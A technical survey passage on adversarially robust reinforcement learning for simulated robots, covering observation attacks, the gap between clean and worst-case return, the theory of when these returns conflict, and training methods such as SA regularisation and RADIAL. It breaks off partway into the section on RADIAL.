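# Clean return, attacked return and model size in adversarially robust reinforcement learning

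## Observation attacks and the two returns they separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Adversarially robust reinforcement learning deals with agents whose inputs someone may tamper with. For example, a walking robot reads its joint angles from sensors. If an attacker shifts the readings a little, the robot picks motor commands for a posture it is not in, and it may fall. With accurate readings, the same robot running the same program walks well. The agent therefore has two scores, one with accurate inputs and one under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that researchers have long treated high scores on both as conflicting aims, although recent theory suggests that the two are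 compatible.

### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent chooses an action a. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a simulated robot, the action is a set of torques at the joints, and the state is a list of numbers giving the positions and velocities of the body parts, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for such tasks. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

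The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task. Theorists usually discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Experimental papers mostly report the undiscounted return, averaged over many episodes.

### An attacker between the environment and the agent

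Early papers on the subject fooled trained game-playing agents by altering the images they received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave such attacks a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each time step now has four parts:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with a false observation ŝ, which must lie in a permitted set B(s) around s.
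3. The policy draws an action from π(·|ŝ), as though ŝ were the truth.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s.

Their example is a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. The reading is wrong, so the car plans from the wrong position and drives into a wall. The attacker never moved the car, so all the damage came through the action the car chose.

In most papers, B(s) contains every observation in which no number differs from its true value by more than ε, the attack budget. This set is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. For robots, Zhang and colleagues applied the limit to normalised observations, so that angles and velocities share a common scale. The attacker can use the full budget at every step.

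Other kinds of robustness have similar names. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by which part of the decision process is uncertain: the observations, the actions, or the transitions and rewards. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the physics may differ from what it trained on, for example because a limb is heavier. An observation attack changes what the agent sees and leaves the physics alone. The attacks discussed here also happen at test time, against a finished policy. Designers may use their own attacker during training, but the real attacks come only afterwards. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) makes this distinction explicit.

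### Clean return, worst-case return and the gap between them

A policy's clean return is its expected total reward when its observations are accurate. Its attacked return is its expected total reward under a specified observation attack. Its worst-case return is the attacked return under the strongest attacker within the budget, and its robustness gap is the clean return minus the worst-case return.

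For a fixed policy, a strongest attacker always exists. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the worst-case value V of each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p is the probability of the next state s′, and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ appears only as the policy's input, while rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges to the worst-case value.

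That works for a small grid of states. A robot with continuous positions and velocities has infinitely many states, so experimenters run several attackers and keep the lowest score. A better attacker might have lowered the score further, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap, apart from sampling noise.

The gap between clean and attacked return can be very large. Li and colleagues trained an agent without an attacker on a simulated hopping robot and measured a clean return of 3,081. The most damaging of six attacks cut the return to 79. They report the change as a fraction of clean return, which in this case is −0.974. The fraction can fall below −1 because an attacked agent may end up with a negative return. On a four-legged robot, the return fell from 5,381 to −3,107, a change of −1.577.

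A weak attack can happen to raise an agent's return. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report a robustly trained agent that scored 4,292 with accurate observations and 4,986 with random noise added. The worst-case return cannot exceed the clean return, because the strongest attacker can always leave the observations unchanged.

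### Domination and the frontier

A policy can have a small gap between clean and attacked return and still perform badly. An agent that ignores its observations, for example, has a gap of zero but will probably fall over immediately.

It helps to plot policies as points, with clean return on the horizontal axis and worst-case return on the vertical. Every point lies on or below the diagonal, and its vertical distance from the diagonal is its robustness gap. Consider three invented policies:

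| Policy | Clean return | Worst-case return | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| B | 2,400 | 1,500 | 900 |
| C | 900 | 850 | 50 |

C has by far the smallest gap, but B is a better choice because it has higher clean and attacked returns. One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on both returns and better on at least one, so B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher clean return and B has the higher attacked return.

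The policies that no available policy dominates form the performance-robustness frontier, here A and B. Moving along it from A to B costs 600 points of clean return and buys 1,000 points of worst-case return. "Available" matters a good deal in that definition. If someone finds a fourth policy at (3,100, 1,600), A and B both drop off the frontier, and what looked like a price for robustness was only a limit of the training methods tried so far. (Attacked regret, a related measure, sets a policy's worst-case return against the clean return of some comparison policy.)

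### The test tasks and the training algorithm

Most of the evidence comes from four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the simplest, described on the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent controls a two-dimensional one-legged figure. The policy takes 11 numbers as input and outputs three torques. At every step the agent earns one point for staying upright plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops to a height of 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

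Walker2d adds a second set of legs so that the robot walks instead of hopping. Gym's *Walker2D* description lists 17 observations and six torques. HalfCheetah, a running robot, has the same counts, and the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page specifies a negative reward for moving backward. Ant is a three-dimensional body with four legs and eight torques. The current version has 105 observations, according to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, but the robustness papers generally used an older version with 111.

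The usual attack budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. Papers have used these values for years, so their scores are roughly comparable. The values are conventions and are not based on the error of any real sensor.

Nearly all the agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two stages. It runs the current policy to collect data, then makes several passes over those data, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the others. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, PPO looks at the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and gives no further credit once the ratio has moved past a limit, typically 20% either way. The limit matters a great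 deal. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with it and −0.39 without it. (They write the limit as ε too, but it has nothing to do with the attack budget.)

Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected return from a given state. Both networks are very small by current standards. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units for the policy, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still uses the same architecture.

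### Six attacks

Six attacks recur in the experiments:

- **Random noise** draws ŝ at random from the permitted set.
- The **critic-guided** attack searches for the ŝ to which the agent's own critic assigns the lowest value.
- **Maximal action difference (MAD)** searches for the ŝ that changes the policy's distribution over actions the most.
- **Robust Sarsa (RS)** trains a new network to estimate the return that follows each action, then searches for the ŝ that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimate.
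- **SA-RL** trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, with the agent's reward, sign reversed, as the attacker's reward.
- **PA-AD** also trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, but the attacker learns which action to provoke, and a separate search finds an ŝ that provokes it.

Zhang and colleagues introduced MAD and RS in 2020 and SA-RL in 2021. Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced PA-AD in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), where they compared five of the six attacks on ordinary PPO agents, one agent per task, over 50 episodes each. The critic-guided scores below come from Zhang and colleagues (2021), whose other scores for these agents agree with Sun's.

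| Task | ε | Clean | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

An experimenter who stopped at random noise would put the Hopper agent's gap at 1,066 points. PA-AD puts it at 3,007.

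The critic-guided attack did less harm than random noise on two of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out a flaw in it in 2020. The attack uses the critic's value for the false observation ŝ, but the agent is still in the true state s, and the harm comes from taking an action in s that suits ŝ. A false observation can have a very low value and still lead to a sensible action. RS corrects this by evaluating the action in the true state.

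The two learned attackers did the most damage on every task, but neither is always stronger. SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD on HalfCheetah. On the Hopper agent that Li and colleagues trained, SA-RL cut the return to 79 and PA-AD only to 823, the reverse of the order in the table. Such differences may be partly due to how carefully the experimenter tuned each attacker, which Andam and colleagues found to matter a lot.

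### Why errors compound, and why planning pays

Errors caused by an observation attack compound in control tasks, unlike in image classification, where one wrong label doesn't affect the next image. A bad action puts the robot in a worse state, where it must choose its next action from another distorted observation. Hopper is an extreme case because a fall ends the episode, so the agent loses all later reward. An agent that earns 3,167 points in 1,000 steps averages about 3.2 per step. If it falls at step 200, it keeps about 630 points and loses the remaining 2,500 or so, even if only the last few actions before the fall were wrong.

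The theoretical limit on the damage from an attack also grows quickly with the length of the task. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the largest gap between clean and attacked value at any state is at most α times the largest change the attacker can cause in the policy's action probabilities. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, and γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets is 91 when γ = 0.9 and 9,901 when γ = 0.99, which makes the agent's effective horizon ten times longer. The limit is usually loose.

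Random noise, the critic-guided attack and MAD treat each step separately. RS takes later steps into account because its network estimates all the reward that follows an action, but that estimate assumes no further attacks. Sun and colleagues call step-by-step attackers "myopic" because they try only to make the current action worse. An attacker that plans ahead can accept a step that looks harmless now if it leads towards states where the agent earns little reward.

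SA-RL plans by treating the attack as a Markov decision process. The attacker's state is the true state s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and the agent is part of the environment. Any reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, can then train the attacker to minimise the agent's return over the entire episode. The attacker doesn't need access to the policy network's internals. Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that RS typically brought the Ant and HalfCheetah agents to a halt, with a small positive return, whereas SA-RL made them run backwards, which is why some returns in the table are negative.

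PA-AD leaves the attacker less to learn than SA-RL does. On Ant, an SA-RL attacker has to learn how to set 111 false readings at every step. A PA-AD attacker only learns which eight torques would do the most harm, and the search finds the readings. This probably explains PA-AD's large advantage on Ant, though the search requires access to the policy network.

### Sensitivity and the size of the network

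An attack within a small budget can succeed because the policy network is oversensitive, so that a tiny change in the observation produces a large change in the action, or because the policy itself is fragile. Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed the second case with an agent on a small grid that used no neural network, only an exact table of the best move in each cell. The agent reached its target every time when it saw its true position, but a trained attacker that could report a neighbouring cell instead repeatedly steered it into a trap.

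The Lipschitz constant measures the first kind of weakness. It is the most a network's output can change per unit of change in its input, or formally the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Suppose a Hopper policy has L = 4, with both changes measured by their largest component. An attacker with the usual budget of 0.075 can then shift each torque by at most 0.3 in one step, on a scale from −1 to 1. With L = 40 the limit would be 3, which is wider than the whole scale, so it would give no protection.

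The constant depends on the network's weights, so model size can affect it. Pruning sets individual weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. A Hopper policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,992 weights, not counting the constant offsets, so at 40% sparsity about 2,000 of them are zero. A common rule, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights first. Engineers have mostly pruned networks to save memory and computation. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proposes pruning as a defence against observation attacks, on the grounds that a network with fewer active weights should react less to a false reading.

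## When the best clean policy is also the most robust one

If a robust agent gets a lower return than an ordinary one when nobody attacks, the cause may be imperfect training or the task itself. Solving small problems exactly can separate the two causes, because it removes training error, and any remaining conflict between clean and attacked return comes from the task.

### A task with two states

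In a simple one-step task, the agent is in one of two equally likely states, X or Y. Each state has a matching action that earns a reward of 1. The other state's action earns −1, and a third, safe action earns 0.4 in either state. The attacker can show the agent the wrong state.

Suppose the policy plays the action that matches its observation with probability p and otherwise plays safe. Its returns are

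clean return = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6p

worst-case return = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.4 − 1.4p

Clean and worst-case return are both 0.4 at p = 0, and they are 1 and −1 respectively at p = 1. Policies in between lie on the straight line joining these points, where each 0.1 gain in clean return lowers worst-case return by about 0.23. No policy lies above the line. Deliberately playing the wrong action with a small probability x would raise worst-case return by 0.6x but lower clean return by 1.4x, and matching more often to recover that clean return would lower worst-case return by about 3.3x.

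Better training can't remove this conflict, because the agent can't tell a true X from a false one and has to treat them the same way. If the attacker is present with probability q, the expected return is 0.4 + (0.6 − 2q)p, so the agent should always match when q is below 0.3 and always play safe when q is above 0.3.

Clean and attacked return need not conflict if the attack budget is small enough. Suppose the agent sees a sensor reading, 0 for X and 1 for Y, and the attacker can shift it by at most ε. If ε is below 0.5, readings from X stay below 0.5 and readings from Y stay above it. A policy that acts on whichever value is nearer the reading therefore earns 1 with or without the attacker.

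With ε between 0.5 and 1, the attacker can't make X look like Y, but it can show the agent 0.5 in both states. When the agent sees 0.5, playing safe is the best it can do. It can still trust a reading of exactly 0 or 1, because only one state could have produced it. A policy that matches on trustworthy readings and plays safe on ambiguous ones has a clean return of 1 and a worst-case return of 0.4, and no policy can beat either figure. Its robustness gap is 0.6 even though being robust doesn't lower its clean return, so a large gap alone doesn't show a trade-off.

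### A best policy for every state may not exist

In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is always a policy that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and it needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that both facts can fail under observation attacks. Their counterexample has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, stay and move. Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show any state as any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step is worth 100. (The transitions printed in the paper's appendix conflict with its rewards in S2 and S3. The version here reproduces the paper's values.)

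The best clean policy moves in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which is worth 100 from any start. The attacker defeats it by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. The agent then stays where it should move and moves where it should stay, and earns nothing. Policies that ignore their observations are immune:

| Policy | Worst-case value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
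| Best clean policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from every state. To be best, a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, and at least 50 from S1. Earning 100 from S2 and S3 requires a reward at every step, so the policy must always stay when it sees either of them. If it ever moves on seeing S1, the attacker can show S1 while the agent is in S2 or S3, and the value from those states drops below 100. If it never moves on seeing S1, it is the "always stay" policy, which earns nothing from S1.

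The proof relies on a conflict between starting states, not between clean and attacked return. Once a designer decides how often episodes start in each state, a finite task like this one has a policy with the highest average worst-case return. For example, a policy that stays with probability 0.9 whatever it observes is worth about 61 from S1, 66 from S2 and 63 from S3, which beats the coin flip from every state. It beats "always stay" if episodes start in S1, but not if all three starts are equally likely. The example also contains a conflict between clean and attacked return, because the only policy that earns 100 from every state without an attacker earns nothing under attack.

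Uncertain physics doesn't cause the same difficulty. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that a deterministic policy can be optimal against the worst transition probabilities when the uncertainty for each state and action is independent of the rest. In that setting the agent sees the true state, so it can pick the best action for each state separately. Under an observation attack, the agent may be shown S1 when it is in S2 or S3, and it would then take the action it chose for S1. Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with a memory of past observations might avoid this problem.

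### When no false observation changes the right action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that states without a best robust policy are rare in practice. Their main examples are Atari video games, in which the attacker changes each pixel slightly. The change may fool a neural network, but it doesn't move the ball in the picture, so the best action stays the same.

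To make this exact, let Q*(s,a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, with accurate observations. The best actions in s are those with the highest Q*(s,a). The consistency assumption is that, for every state s and every state s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε,

argmaxₐ Q*(s′,a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s,a)

In words, every observation that the attacker may show has exactly the same best actions as the true state.

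Under this assumption, the best clean policy is also the best policy against the strongest attacker, from every state. An agent following it picks an action that is best for the false observation, and by assumption that action is also best in the true state, so the attacker can't lower the agent's return. No other policy can do better under attack, because a policy's worst-case return never exceeds its clean return.

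*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restates the result by restricting the attacker instead of the task. In its intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process, the attacker may show only observations that are within the budget and have the same best actions as the true state. The conclusion then holds for any task the paper covers. It is still an open question how much a real attacker, limited only by the budget, can gain from the other observations.

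Li and colleagues argue that it gains little, based on a theorem about where those observations matter. Every exceptional state lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best, or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They expect both kinds of state to be rare in complex tasks, and estimate the volume of exceptional states at around ε^d, where d is the number of state dimensions.

### Near the decision boundaries

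That estimate is too optimistic for most control tasks. The volume of a small ball around an isolated point is proportional to ε^d, but ties between actions seldom occur only at isolated points. The states within ε of a boundary where the best action changes from "left" to "right" form a band about 2ε thick. In a unit cube with 11 dimensions, the number of observations in Hopper, and with a budget of ε = 0.075, ε^11 is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, but the band around a flat boundary parallel to one face fills 15% of the cube.

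Taken literally, the consistency assumption rules out such boundaries. In a connected state space, any state can be reached from any other in steps shorter than ε. If no step changes the best actions, the same actions are best everywhere and the agent doesn't need observations. In a task where the agent does need them, the assumption can hold exactly only if the states fall into clusters separated by more than the attacker's budget, such as the readings 0 and 1 in the two-state task.

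The theory also assumes a finite set of actions, but the simulated robots choose torques from a continuous range. The best torque usually changes a little with every change of posture, so almost any false observation breaks the assumption that the best action stays the same.

However, a wrong action near a boundary may reduce the return only slightly. Suppose that, for each action, Q* changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. The attacker shows s′ in place of s, and the agent takes the action that is best in s′. Each action's value differs by at most Kε between s and s′, so the chosen action is at most 2Kε worse in s than the best one. The total loss over an episode is then at most 2Kε/(1 − γ). This bound doesn't need the consistency assumption and also holds for continuous actions. In a smooth task with a small enough budget, the best clean policy is therefore nearly the most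 robust one.

Attacks are dangerous in tasks that aren't smooth. K is huge where a small difference in posture decides whether a robot recovers or falls, and a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the one-step loss by 100. The rarity of such states offers little protection, because an attacker that plans ahead can steer the agent towards them. A trained attacker did this to the grid agent, driving it into a trap even though the agent had an exact table of best moves.

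### Average error and largest error

Agents trained for clean return are very fragile, which is puzzling if the best clean policy is often nearly robust. Li and colleagues attribute this fragility to the fact that ordinary training controls the network's average error, which can be small even when the error is large in a few places.

For example, let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose a network ranks the actions correctly except on ten strips, each 0.0001 wide, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The strips cover only 0.1% of the states, so the average error is tiny and the clean return barely drops. But every state is within 0.05 of the centre of a strip, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can show the agent a reading from a strip and cause a wrong action at every step.

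Li and colleagues proved that there is a task in which an agent can be vulnerable to attack however small the average error in its learned values Q. They measure the distance between Q and the true values Q* by a p-norm, which averages the errors after raising them to the power p. For any finite p and any δ above zero, some Q within δ of Q* chooses wrongly without an attack in only a small share of states, of order δ, but an attacker can provoke a wrong action in almost every state.

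The infinity norm is the largest error anywhere. If it is at most δ, such strips can't exist, because the network can reverse the order of two actions only where their true values differ by no more than 2δ. In the same task, the vulnerable states then shrink to a band of width 2ε + O(δ) around the decision boundary. The band has width 2ε even when δ is zero, so it is a property of the task that better training can't remove.

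Training can't measure the distance to Q* directly, because Q* is unknown. It uses the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between Q(s,a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the largest Bellman error is β, the largest error in Q is at most β/(1 − γ). A small average Bellman error does not, in general, guarantee that the largest error in Q is small. The 2025 paper extends the argument to methods such as PPO by replacing the error in Q with the divergence between the network's action probabilities and those of the improved policy that each update aims at.

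These theorems show that fragile networks with small average errors can exist, but experiments are needed to show that training produces them. Li and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which estimate Q and play the action with the highest estimate, on four Atari games. On RoadRunner, a network trained to minimize the average error scored 43,795 without an attacker and 0 when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range. A network trained to minimize an approximation to the largest error scored 49,500 without the attacker and 48,230 with it.

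The approximation searches the observations near each sampled state for the largest error, then gives more weight to the states where that error is greatest. A version that kept the search but took a plain average over states scored 40,890 clean and 36,760 under attack. A version that used only the worst state in each batch scored 25,160 and 24,540. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the search around each observation. The strip example suggests why. The search finds a narrow strip from every state within ε of it, so the error there is no longer negligible even in a plain average.

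The protection weakened when the attacker had a larger budget than in training. One RoadRunner agent's score fell from 49,398 without an attacker to 28,588 at 3/255 and 15,592 at 5/255. Changing each pixel by 2% of its range would rarely change the best move for the bird, so the network is probably at fault. A rival method's score of 23,248 at 5/255 supports this.

Li and colleagues also tested their method, which they call CAR, on the four simulated robots. The worst-case column gives the lowest score under the usual six attacks:

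| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, worst-case | CAR-PPO, clean | CAR-PPO, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 3,711 | 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 | 336 | 4,755 | 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 5,053 | 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 5,029 | 3,099 |

On three of the four tasks, CAR-PPO had higher clean and attacked returns than ordinary PPO, so PPO's clean return on those tasks did not depend on its being fragile. On Ant, CAR-PPO was more robust, but its clean return was 352 points lower.

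The method doesn't find such policies reliably, though. On Walker2d, changing one training coefficient from 100 to 10 cut the clean return from 4,755 to 3,247 and the worst-case return from 4,303 to 1,098. Raising it to 1,000 did almost as much harm. Gradient training can fail to find a policy that is good on both returns even when one exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, by Li and colleagues, addresses this problem.

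### The price of robustness in linear control

Linear control problems have exact solutions, and in these problems robustness usually does have a price. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, studied systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ + δₜ

Here x is the state and u is the control. The matrix A describes how the state evolves on its own, and B describes how the control moves it. The term w is random noise, and δ is a disturbance that an attacker chooses. The cost grows with the square of the state's distance from zero and with the square of the control. A low cost corresponds to a high return.

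The robust controller minimises its cost against an attacker who must pay γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. (This γ is not a discount factor.) A large γ makes disturbances expensive and the attacker weak. Lee and colleagues compared the robust controller with the best ordinary controller when there is no attacker, and proved that the robust one costs more by at most

O(σ²γ⁻⁴ν⁻¹)

Here σ² is the variance of the random noise, and ν is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian W = Σₜ AᵗBBᵀ(Aᵗ)ᵀ. ν measures how far the controls can push the state with a given amount of energy in the direction where pushing is hardest. The O notation leaves out constants that depend on A, B and the cost weights. The γ⁻⁴ rate applies only when γ is well above the lowest value at which a robust controller exists.

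Controllability matters because the robust controller must guard against disturbances in every direction. If the controls barely move the state in some direction, the controller needs large controls to correct disturbances there, and it uses them even without an attacker.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + buₜ + wₜ + δₜ, with a cost of x² + u² per step and γ² = 10. When b = 1, the robust controller's clean cost is 0.4% above the minimum. Reducing b to 0.5, which halves the effect of each unit of control on the state, raises the excess to 6.6%. Doubling γ² to 20 with b = 1 reduces the excess to 0.1%, about the fourfold drop expected from γ⁻⁴ scaling. Halving b divides ν by four, but the excess grows by much more than a factor of four because the hidden constants also change.

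Lee and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order σ²γ⁻⁴η², where η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the ordinary controller runs it. Both controllers are exactly optimal for their own objectives, so imperfect training can't explain the difference.

These bounds apply to disturbances to the dynamics, where the attacker pushes the state itself and the controller sees the state exactly. This is the reverse of an observation attack. Lee and colleagues analysed measurement errors by studying how to estimate the state from noisy readings. The bounds look similar, but controllability is replaced by observability, which measures how well each direction of the state can be determined from the readings. Robust estimation loses more accuracy when some part of the state barely affects the readings. In their simulations of controllers that had to both estimate the state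 and act on it, poor observability and poor controllability made each other's effects worse.

Even the estimation problem differs from the attacks on simulated robots. Its attacker may disturb the dynamics as well as the readings, and is penalized for the energy it uses rather than held to a fixed limit at each step. The estimator uses the whole history of readings, whereas a standard PPO policy for these robots uses only the current one. The results are therefore better evidence about which tasks require a large sacrifice of clean return for robustness than about how many points Hopper or Ant should lose.

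### Equally robust policies with different clean returns

A robust policy can also lose clean return without improving its worst-case return. In the two-state task with a budget between 0.5 and 1, a policy that always plays safe and one that plays safe only on ambiguous readings both have a worst-case return of 0.4. The first has a clean return of 0.4, and the second has a clean return of 1. Training that optimizes only worst-case return does not favor the second policy over the first.

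*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for uncertain transition probabilities. In its example, the agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action reaches the rewarding state and every policy has a worst-case return of zero. For any other ξ, the second action is better. With ξ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the second action gives a return of 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first.

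Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under all the permitted probabilities and better under some. They proved that a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case always exists, provided that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the other states. Their algorithm finds all the policies with the highest worst-case return, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable probabilities. If several are left, it compares how their returns change as the probabilities move between the two extremes.

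The extra steps add little computing time. On a grid of 100 cells where the agent sometimes slips, the standard software tool PRISM selected the best-effort action in 22% to 90% of cells, depending on the order in which the experimenters listed the actions. Adding the second step raised this to 100%. On a grid of 10,000 cells, the second step added about six seconds to a run of roughly 50 seconds.

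The theorem doesn't cover observation attacks, where one choice of action can apply to several true states. The same tie-break still makes sense there, because if two policies have equal worst-case returns, the one with the lower clean return can't be on the performance-robustness frontier.

Exact ties are unlikely between trained networks, but near-ties can matter just as much. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) describes a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a delayed reward at the end of a long chain of steps, with a discounted value slightly above 1, say 1.01. If the chain has 99 steps and the physics changes so that each step fails with a probability of 1%, the delayed reward is worth only about 0.37, while the immediate reward is still worth 1. An agent that accepts a 1% lower clean return therefore earns nearly three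 times as much when the physics changes.

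## How training objectives set the balance between clean and attacked return

Ordinary PPO maximises clean return and does not account for attacks. Early attempts to fix this by attacking the agent during training failed. When Zhang and colleagues let a critic-guided attacker disturb half of the training steps on Hopper, the finished agent had a clean return of only 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. Most later methods add a robustness term to the training loss, and the weight on that term sets how much clean return the agent should give up for robustness.

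Current methods recombine the main parts of methods from 2020 to 2022: a penalty on changed actions, bounds on the network's outputs, an estimate of worst-case value, and a trained attacker.

### SA regularisation

SA regularisation (SA stands for state-adversarial), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises a policy whose actions change when its observation changes slightly:

loss = PPO loss + κ × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

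The sum runs over the states in the collected data. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A PPO policy for the simulated robots outputs a mean for each torque and draws the torque from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ. For one torque, D is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.2, D is 0.5 for a shift of 0.2 and 0.125 for a shift of 0.1.

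The penalty comes from the earlier bound, which limits the gap between clean and attacked value to α times the largest change in action probabilities. To make this trainable, Zhang and colleagues replaced the change in probabilities with D and the worst state with a sum over visited states. They also replaced α with an adjustable weight κ, because a penalty weighted by α would outweigh the reward, and tried κ between 0.003 and 1. Minimizing the resulting loss no longer guarantees a small gap, because the sum can be small even if the policy is very sensitive in a few states.

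Finding the most damaging ŝ requires a separate search. Plain gradient ascent can't start from the true state, because D is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. One solution adds random noise to each step of the search. Another computes bounds on the policy's outputs over the whole permitted set and penalises the largest change the bounds allow, which overestimates the real maximum. Andam and colleagues found a bug in the original code for the noisy search that made the noise far too small early in training. Later codebases built on that code inherited the bug.

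To see what κ does, take policies A and B from the earlier invented table, with clean returns of 3,000 and 2,400, and suppose their penalties are 5 and 1. If the PPO loss is simply minus the clean return in thousands, the objective prefers the policy with the higher score, where the score is clean return − κ × penalty:

| κ | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | A |
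| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | A |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | B |

The preference switches at κ = 0.15, where κ times the difference in penalty (4) equals the difference in return (0.6). B is preferred above that value because its actions are steadier, which helps under attack only if steadier actions do less damage. The calculation doesn't include worst-case return.

At κ = 0, the penalty disappears and training maximizes only clean return. At very large κ, even a small penalty outweighs any reward, so the policy must respond identically to any two observations within the attack budget of each other. If steps within that budget connect all the states, the best policy under this objective is the best one that ignores its observations, which has no robustness gap but may earn very little. Increasing κ therefore shifts the objective from the highest clean return to the smallest gap, and the highest worst-case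 return may occur at an intermediate value.

### RADIAL

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, kept the reward inside the robustness term. Their method, RADIAL, minimises

loss = κ × PPO loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss

Here κ works in the opposite direction. Training is ordinary at κ = 1, and smaller values put more weight on robustness.

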